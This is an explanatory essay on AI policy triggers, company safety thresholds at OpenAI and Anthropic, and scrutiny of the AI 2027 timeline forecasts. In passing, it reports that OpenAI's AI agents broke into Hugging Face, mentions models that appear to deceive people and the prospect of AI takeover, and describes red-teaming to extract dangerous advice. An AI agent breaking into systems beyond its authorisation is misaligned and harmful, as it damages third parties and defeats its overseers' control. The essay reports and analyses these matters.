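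Better evidence would make that choice easier. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether there is a real risk of AI systems causing a catastrophe by acting against their users' intentions. They want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how much they would learn from it. There is very little research on how attackers actually use AI, for example, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports. In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues likewise called for policy that produces evidence as well as using it.

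The case for waiting is much weaker when the danger is an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can do harm without the slow changes that companies have to make. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he thinks its security risks justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that AI also helps defenders, who can find and repair weaknesses in their systems before an attack. But the defenders are often hospitals, utilities and government offices, which first have to adopt new tools and change their routines. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, attackers may have the advantage for years.

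Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI systems can do and whether that alters existing dangers, but they say changes to workforce policy can follow observed effects such as job losses. The workforce recommendation fits badly with their own estimate that better unemployment insurance and retraining take years to set up, because the help would come too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

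## The case for deciding in advance what evidence will trigger action

People who disagree about how soon AI will cause disruption can still agree on what they would do if certain evidence appeared. Some researchers therefore want governments and companies to decide now what evidence will trigger each action and who must take it. Nobody would then have to act on an unproven forecast or restart the argument when the first signs appear.

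### The 1976 swine flu programme

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It was related to the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and most people under 50 had no immunity to it. At the request of the US health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the government's response from files and interviews in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978).

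On 10 March the Center for Disease Control (CDC) asked its vaccination advisers what to do. According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they never argued about these figures at the meeting. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would switch from preparing to vaccinate everybody to stockpiling the vaccine. He wanted an answer based on both how far the disease had spread and how far the preparations had progressed, but nobody gave him one.

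The CDC's director, David Sencer, had discussed stockpiling with his staff the day before and dismissed it. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while infected people fell ill within days, so air travellers might spread the disease across the country before a late vaccination campaign could work. In a memorandum to his superiors, he presented manufacture, planning and vaccination as a single "go or no go" decision, to be made within two weeks. Only manufacture was that urgent, because the drug companies had to buy eggs to make the vaccine.

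President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. On 16 December officials suspended the programme to examine evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

Swine flu had not reappeared in the six months after Ford's announcement, but he had no agreed reason to change course. In *Reflections*, the book's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg explain that he had set no conditions for doing so in March. He was "stuck" as long as his health officials told him that a pandemic was possible, with a probability they called unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred the government to order the vaccine at once but start mass vaccination only on a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak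 of a given size. Leading sceptics told the pair that they could have planned a campaign and vaccinated people within two months if the virus had returned.

This trigger could have failed, because two months might have been too slow if Sencer's staff were right about air travel. But most of the advisers' estimates put the chance of no pandemic at 80% or higher, and Sencer had hardly thought about what mass vaccination would look like in that case. Waiting for a trigger also requires good monitoring. The World Health Organization recommended "wait and see" in 1976, but it relied on an uneven surveillance system, according to *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010).

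### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop a similar idea for AI companies, which he explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have safeguards Y in place if one of its models has capability X, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. People who expect the capability soon can support this because it should bring safeguards soon, and so can people who expect it late or never, since they would be agreeing to little more than testing.

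Researchers have proposed something similar for governments. The news site Transformer described their plan in 2024 as a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for catastrophes that developers can prevent. He thought that when harm builds up through many smaller incidents, it may be better to notice and react. Job losses would probably build up this way, so a trigger for acting on them has to use early effects instead of capabilities.

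### Two triggers worked through

Every trigger needs a measure and a threshold, and the threshold has to come well before the harm. The safety margin between them should be at least:

margin = speed of change × (reporting delay + time to confirm + lead time)

Somebody must also prepare the action beforehand, and a named person must have a deadline for taking it. There should also be a rule for standing down, because officials may hesitate to start something they don't know how to end. The triggers below have all these parts. Their details are illustrative, though Karnofsky suggested the 10% figure for weapons.

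| Part | Job losses | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Unemployment of 8% in a fixed list of office occupations before help arrives | An AI model that gives a novice more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Measure | Monthly unemployment rate in those occupations, normally 3% | Quick written tests, then a laboratory trial with volunteers |
| Threshold | 5% for three months in a row | The model does as well as human experts on the written tests |
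| Who acts | The labour secretary | The head of a government testing body |
| Prepared action | Longer unemployment benefits, already in law | Strict safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Deadline | First payments within three months | Safeguards in place before release, or no release |
| Standing down | No new claims after six months below 4% | Lighter safeguards if the trial rules out a success rate above 10% |

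The 5% threshold for job losses follows from the formula. In a fast disruption, unemployment in these occupations might rise by half a percentage point a month. Suppose the statistics office takes one month to publish each figure, officials wait two more months to confirm the first reading, and payments take three months to begin. The margin is then 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 3 points, which puts the threshold at 5%. But if officials still had to pass a law and set up the benefits, and payments took three years to begin, the margin would be 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 36) = 19.5 points. The threshold would then be negative, so no unemployment rate could give enough warning.

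An ordinary recession could also push unemployment above 5%. The benefits would still be justified, since people without work need money whatever the cause. But there is little point in retraining people to leave occupations that will soon recover, so the labour secretary could fund retraining only if unemployment had risen by at least two percentage points more in the listed occupations than elsewhere.

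For the weapons trigger, Karnofsky imagines a novice with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The trial would use a harmless pathogen and compare volunteers with and without access to the AI model. Such trials take a long time, so in this example the quick tests trigger the safeguards, and the trial's result determines whether they are relaxed. A model might pass the quick tests only because it had memorised similar questions, but that would cause a false alarm, not a missed danger.

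If none of 40 volunteers using the model succeeded, the testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 7%, and the company could relax its safeguards. If one succeeded, the observed rate would be only 2.5%, but the true rate could still be as high as 11%, so the safeguards would stay. With only 20 volunteers, the true rate could be as high as 14% even if none succeeded. The testers would also have to work hard to get the model's best performance, because later users might find better prompts or give it more tools.

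The safeguards have to work against people who try to get around them. Karnofsky suggests hiring a team to try to extract dangerous advice, and accepting the safeguards only if the team fails. The company must also protect the model's weights, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For the same reason, a company could not publish the weights of a model above the threshold.

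### Different evidence for different policies

Sarma and colleagues also tie security policy to what AI systems can do and labour policy to observed effects. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so government testers need access before release. Research funding, infrastructure and training for specialists need no trigger in their scheme, because stopping and starting these investments is expensive.

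They want governments to set aside money and build up benefits and retraining in advance, then activate them when layoffs occur. This deals with the long lead time, but it still depends on disruption taking years. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Retraining could then fail to lead to work, even if governments funded it on schedule.

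Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional exams, reached top scores on benchmarks their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and spread rapidly among consumers. None of these milestones by itself led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues would use thresholds only to start a reassessment, for example when AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own.

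A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It lists conditions that someone in 2020 might have chosen for pausing AI development, such as a model that appears to deceive people. The post argues that companies should pause because AI models have now met or nearly met all of these conditions.

Nobody had decided in advance what to do when these milestones were reached, so they don't show whether triggers work. They do show that a remarkable result can prompt little government action, which is a reason to agree on a response early. They also show how easy it is to choose a bad threshold. An automatic pause the first time a system passed a professional exam would probably have been a false alarm, since a system can pass the exam without being able to do the job.

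An automatic response is most suitable when the action is cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra security checks or temporary benefits. A compulsory review is safer for something as costly as a pause, though it gives opponents of acting another chance to argue against it.

### What companies did at their own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced more safeguards, testing and security controls.

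Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. In August 2026, its hacking ability was so strong in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened its security before reaching a final decision, which is the kind of safety margin Karnofsky recommends. It also slowed Astra's release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites another reason for caution besides the threshold, a recent incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

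On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted its most powerful hacking tools and warned customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released Astra a few days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

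The threshold made OpenAI more careful but did not stop the release. OpenAI's rules allowed the release if the safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI judges this itself, with advice from an internal group of its leaders. It had also loosened the wording before Astra arrived. Under the version that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk score after safeguards was High or lower. It is even harder for an outsider to check whether a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk than to check such a score.

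Anthropic made a more explicit promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protection against chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had joined Anthropic by then, credits the policy with getting busy people across the company to cooperate on blocking dangerous requests. He believes the protection would have been weaker without it.

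In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act when models reached the thresholds, but they had moved slowly. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

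Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Even so, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments.

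Anthropic also changed what it was watching for. Its next threshold for AI research had been a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Williams and Freund report that the threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic also removed cyber operations from the policy, which had listed them for assessment but never set a formal threshold for them. Six months later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cyber operations.

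### Do triggers bind when obeying them is costly?

Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to slow down or pause while its competitors continued. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision. He had wanted to change the policy for about a year, so he had a reason to stress its faults, but the pressure he describes is easy to believe because the company with the most to lose from a positive test also ran and interpreted the tests.

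He doesn't believe any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The record so far is consistent with this. The two companies accepted extra engineering work, some inconvenience for customers and a slower release, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but this is not a clear exception because it announced no threshold that required the delay.

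In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped outside auditors and regulation would follow, perhaps with rules ready to use in about two years. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But in February 2026 he saw no law that came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

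If every company published comparable figures, rapid progress would at least be harder to hide. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi), in November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and invited other companies to do the same. OpenAI also proposed using the measure to pace AI development. But perplexity alone can't show whether a model is good at hacking or biology, and outsiders would need a way to check the companies' figures.

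Governments can make a trigger harder to ignore by approving the action and the money in advance. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested this for swine flu, in case a hostile budget office or a White House during an election campaign tried to block vaccination later. If a legislature did the same for unemployment benefits, payments would begin once the threshold was reached unless somebody publicly decided to stop them. By contrast, Anthropic could escape its commitment to pause by rewriting its own policy.

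## Can the model behind a forecast be checked before any of it comes due?

Whoever sets a trigger has to estimate how fast a danger will grow. That estimate often comes from a model, a set of assumptions and equations that turns present data into future dates. Long before those dates arrive, people can test the model by listing its assumptions, changing them one at a time, running it on past data and getting outsiders to rerun the code. They can also compare the forecast with similar ones from the past and ask who would gain if people believed it. A competent person can do most of this in days or weeks.

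There is a well-documented check of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. The model's authors published about 300 lines of code, and *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) sets out what its pseudonymous writer thought was wrong with the model. He is a computational physicist, not an AI researcher, and he looked only at the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive.

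### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose AI systems have a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability, and a forecaster wants to know when that horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR fitted doubling times to different periods of the same data and got 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and 196 days since 2019. At those rates, seven doublings take about 20, 30 and 45 months, so the choice of period alone can move the date by about two years.

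The choice of target matters as much. titotal reports that two of the *AI 2027* forecasters disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, while Eli Lifland chose ten years to allow for the limits of METR's tests. The table gives the months needed to reach each target from a horizon of 16 hours.

| Target horizon | Doublings | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
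|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (a month and a half) | 4.0 | 12 months | 17 months | 26 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 10.3 | 30 months | 44 months | 66 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic also wanted 80% reliability rather than 50%. By titotal's rough estimate, the horizon at 80% was about a quarter of the horizon at 50%. If that ratio still holds, reaching 80% takes two more doublings, which adds 6 to 13 months to every figure in the table.

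METR's doubling times predate a correction in March 2026 that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short. The table also uses a constant doubling time. If the first doubling takes 131 days, seven doublings take 30 months at a constant doubling time, 22 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 41 months if each takes 10% more.

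Other assumptions are harder to vary because they aren't numbers, such as the assumption that METR's tasks resemble real research, or that more computing power, data and engineering will be enough. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call the second kind of progress "grind" and contrast it with "insight", which depends on new ideas. Project managers often estimate grind quite well, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Anyone who extends a trend therefore needs to argue that AI requires no new insights, which Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters often failed to do.

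### A curve that reaches infinity

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, doubling every 4.5 months. They gave a probability of roughly 40–45% to "superexponential" (faster than exponential) growth, which they modeled by making each doubling take 10% less time than the last. Most of the remaining probability went to a constant doubling time.

The forecasters' write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal worked out the formula for this curve. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, the horizon after time t is:

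H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the forecasters' numbers, the horizon reaches about 5 years of work after 36 months and about 240 years after 40 months. It becomes infinite after 45 months (T/α), whatever the starting horizon, and beyond that the formula gives nonsense. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035.

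The forecasters could defend the curve as a short-term approximation, because they stopped using it once the horizon reached their threshold. But α still has a large effect. The curve reaches infinity after 90 months if α is 5%, and after 22.5 months if α is 20%. The forecasters chose 10% with little explanation and used it in every run.

The forecasters' main argument was that longer tasks need few extra skills. They thought going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than long ones. The forecasters also pointed to faster growth in 2024–25, but that evidence rested on few data points, and the faster growth could have been a one-off gain.

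Another of their arguments supported the opposite conclusion. They noted that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. If so, older models were ready well before their release dates, and the horizon has grown more slowly than it appears. Lifland agreed to drop this argument.

Kokotajlo and Lifland still consider superexponential growth plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier to them than going from one day to ten. titotal replied that on their curve the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. A company could not gain much computing power or data in that time, so he asked what would cause the improvement. A commenter made a better case for very long horizons by arguing that an AI system that is generally as capable as people, and gets as much time as they do, should match them on tasks of any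 length. That suggests the horizon will eventually become enormous, but it doesn't help estimate when.

### Running the model on past data

Backtesting means running a model on past data to see whether it reproduces what happened. The *AI 2027* model included a multiplier for how much AI systems speed up AI research, which the forecasters set at about 1.1 for early 2025. When titotal ran the model backwards, he got about 0.6 for 2022. Those figures imply that AI progress became about 80% faster in three years (titotal gives 66%, which doesn't match the figures). But Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, thought that AI tools had made progress in algorithms only 3–30% faster.

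This fault looks easy to repair by modelling human and AI work separately, as a commenter suggested, so that only AI's contribution shrinks as the model runs backwards. The poor fit to METR's measurements was more serious. The forecasters applied the research speed-up to every curve, so even the one they called "exponential" grew faster than exponentially. Jurkovic's median version of that curve fitted the past measurements only loosely, and his superexponential curve fitted them worse.

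*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes most of the criticism but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This is partly fair, because past data can't fully support a forecast that a trend will change. But a model that fits past data poorly needs other evidence, and the forecasters relied mostly on intuition.

A good fit to past data wouldn't have confirmed the model either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months of work. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by finding reasons to ignore some of the data. The fastest reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, METR's long-term trend reached it in 2031, and a curve that levelled off never reached it.

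### What outsiders found in the code

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a different version of their model, which began with the date when AI systems would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. In the write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores, which gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But titotal found that the code never used this result. Instead, it used ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. He first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list the ranges. Readers could still easily have thought the ranges came from the data.

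The team had also published a graph of rising time horizons, drawn with a simpler formula than either version of the model, in which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. When a new AI system landed close to the line, Kokotajlo described it as consistent with the forecast. Lifland later said that new systems would have been slightly above the line on a correct graph, which would be slight evidence for even earlier dates. People had been comparing new results with a line that the model did not produce, though the mistake did not favour the forecast.

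Outsiders can easily miss such problems. *The practical value of flawed models* describes someone who had earlier rerun the code with the chance of superexponential growth set to almost zero, because that assumption looked suspicious. He did not notice how strange the curve was, or several of the other faults.

### How the authors replied and what they changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent their model, promised to explain the RE-Bench ranges, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a useful forecast has to include important influences that nobody has measured, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Lifland estimated that if their other choices were kept, the chance of superhuman coders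 by the end of 2027 would still be above 10% without superexponential growth.

Lifland also admitted that he had probably tuned the numbers "to some extent" to fit his existing beliefs. This makes the model much weaker evidence, because its dates partly reflect the forecasters' own opinions. One commenter thought it was better to read the model as a check that the team's expectations didn't contradict known trends. That use is reasonable, but much more modest than predicting a date.

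Before the critique appeared, Lifland had released an update that allowed α to vary and moved the model's median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030. In July 2025, he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By January 2026, the team had built a new model, and his median was 2035.

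The new model may have been wrong in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI systems in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

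Lifland and colleagues' new dates need the same checks as the old ones. They extended several simple trends and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But some of those trends use self-reported productivity gains or Anthropic's own figures, so the agreement among the trends is weaker evidence than it looks. They also kept only the simulation runs from their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. Filtering the runs this way makes sense only if the model had the right structure and the wrong numbers, but they had not yet worked out why it failed.

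Few forecasting models get even this much scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. One example is Biological Anchors, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when AI will arrive partly from the computing power of the human brain, estimates of which differ by orders of magnitude. Several people criticised the model thoughtfully, but nobody built the rival versions that are normal in climate science. Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for replications, competing models and "red teams" that look for ways a forecast could fail. Much of this checking now depends on volunteers like titotal, who worked in his spare time.

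### What happened to similar predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In 95 of them, the forecaster gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The experts' dates often differed by 50 years or more.

Many forecasters, however, put AI about the same distance in the future. Twenty-one of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placed it 16 to 25 years away. Of the 95 predictions, the 15 that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The pair rejected the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

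The study is a good reason to distrust a date that rests only on an expert's opinion. Experts do best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the arrival of AI gets that kind of practice. But the comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because by 2012 only predictions of early dates could have failed. Someone who predicted AI by 2050 could not yet be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also counted a whole survey as one prediction, which gives a lot of weight to individuals who chose to publish a date.

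Recent forecasts don't follow the pattern in which AI is always about 20 years away. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave even odds that people would lose the ability to prevent an AI takeover by 2030. In January 2026, his median for AGI was December 2030. The date had barely moved in five years, so the remaining time had roughly halved, though he could still be wrong about the date.

In a later study of five famous AI predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. This supports building a model for *AI 2027*, but a model has less of an advantage when experts choose most of its numbers by judgement.

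### Who gains if people believe the forecast

AI companies can raise more money if investors expect rapid progress, and they produce or pay for some of the data that forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a substantially different one. Both cases involve tests of AI systems, not forecasting models, but a forecaster who extends a trend in test scores will repeat any bias in them.

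Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and to disclose their funding more clearly. Their own review shows how hard full independence is, since they used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft it. They disclosed this and said they had found no consistent bias in the models' errors.

Forecasters also have something to gain even when no company pays them. Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, its authors reported almost a million visitors to their website and many podcast invitations. When readers asked why the timeline forecast had no prominent warning about its guesswork, Lifland said he worried that a warning would make people dismiss the forecast as useless, and added that this might be "motivated reasoning". Critics want readers too, and companies facing regulation gain if people think the danger is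 distant.

An incentive helps a checker decide where to look, though it doesn't make a forecast wrong. If a company would profit from a high figure and is the only source for it, outsiders should try to verify that figure first. Checkers can also ask whether belief in the forecast could help it come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Investors who believe in rapid AI progress may likewise fund more of it.

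### A bad argument can have a true conclusion

Finding a serious fault in a model removes a reason to believe its forecast, but gives little reason to believe the opposite. For example, one of titotal's six curves continued the faster growth of 2024–25 at a constant rate, without superexponential growth or any extra speed-up from AI research, and still reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027.

titotal endorsed none of the six curves. He advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that could "blow up in your face" if they were badly wrong. A commenter agreed, but replied that extreme uncertainty has to include superhuman coders in 2027, and that failing to prepare for them is also a plan that could go badly wrong.

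## Does a forecaster's early record say anything about the later claims?

A forecast about 2027 usually includes predictions for earlier years, and people can now score many of those for 2025 and 2026. A good score is a reason to trust the forecaster more, though less so if people with the opposite view would have scored just as well.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. For each numerical prediction, the team estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

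That figure depends on how the team averaged. It graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The team preferred to combine the predictions within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. This lowered the team's own grade, so the choice wasn't self-serving. It was also sensible, because the team was mostly unsure about what AI systems would be able to do with a given amount of computing power.

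The parts differ far more than the averages do.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon for coding | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
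| AI R&D acceleration | Rising through 2025 | 17% of the predicted pace |

The time horizon scores 1.04 only when the team compares it with the path its model produced, and 0.66 when compared with the faulty graph the team had published. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers a different measure. Using OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, he found that the 80% horizon there grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implied.

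The 17% for AI R&D acceleration is easy to misread because Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their estimate of the starting point, as they explained in comments on a post on the blog Second Thoughts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they first thought AI was making research 1.13 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.25 for the end of the year. Later they decide that the true figures were 1.02 and 1.15. Measured from the original starting point, the speed-up grew by 0.02 instead of 0.12, which is 17%. Measured from the revised one, it grew by 0.13, slightly more than predicted. So the team may have predicted the trend correctly but misjudged the level, which is still a serious error because the scenario's 2027 events depend on it. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the team was comparing one estimate with another.

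An outside check reached a result similar to the team's own grading, though it sounds much more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario. Five months' worth of events in six months is 83% of the scenario's pace, which is close to the median of the team's 15 grades. The check also covered the predictions that were easiest to verify, as its author admits.

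*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% and used 75% in its calculations. But the team had also changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a clear miss on SWE-bench, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. The rise therefore doesn't show that events were catching up with the scenario.

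The team's largest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, which had not grown at all in the survey the team used. In the forum discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a co-author suggested leaving this prediction out because public attention doesn't make AI systems improve faster. That is a good reason to exclude it when calculating dates, but not when grading the whole scenario. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter also did badly. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, but the team has seen no sign of this.

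Dividing the predicted time to an event by the relative pace of progress gives an adjusted date. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its rapid acceleration begins 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months of progress take 32 months, which moves the acceleration to late 2027. At 75% they take 28 months (mid-2027), and at 60% they take 35 months (early 2028). At the first grading, the team also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved its adjusted date to mid-2028.

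The division assumes that a ratio measured during gradual progress will hold when progress is rapid. *Introducing AI 2027*, from Astral Codex Ten, says the team expected AI agents to improve gradually in 2025 and 2026 and to become good enough to speed up AI research substantially only in 2027, so every grade so far comes from the gradual period. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories, and that the first can come true without the second. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo said in November 2026 that the explosion would be happening "in 2027 after all", but he needed new evidence about AI research to say so.

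### What 421 forecasters got right about 2025

One team's score could be luck, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. They were answering a survey by AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, or not at all. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

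| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
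| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the results of most tests of AI systems well. They did worse on AI's effects in the world, forecasting half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast too little, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

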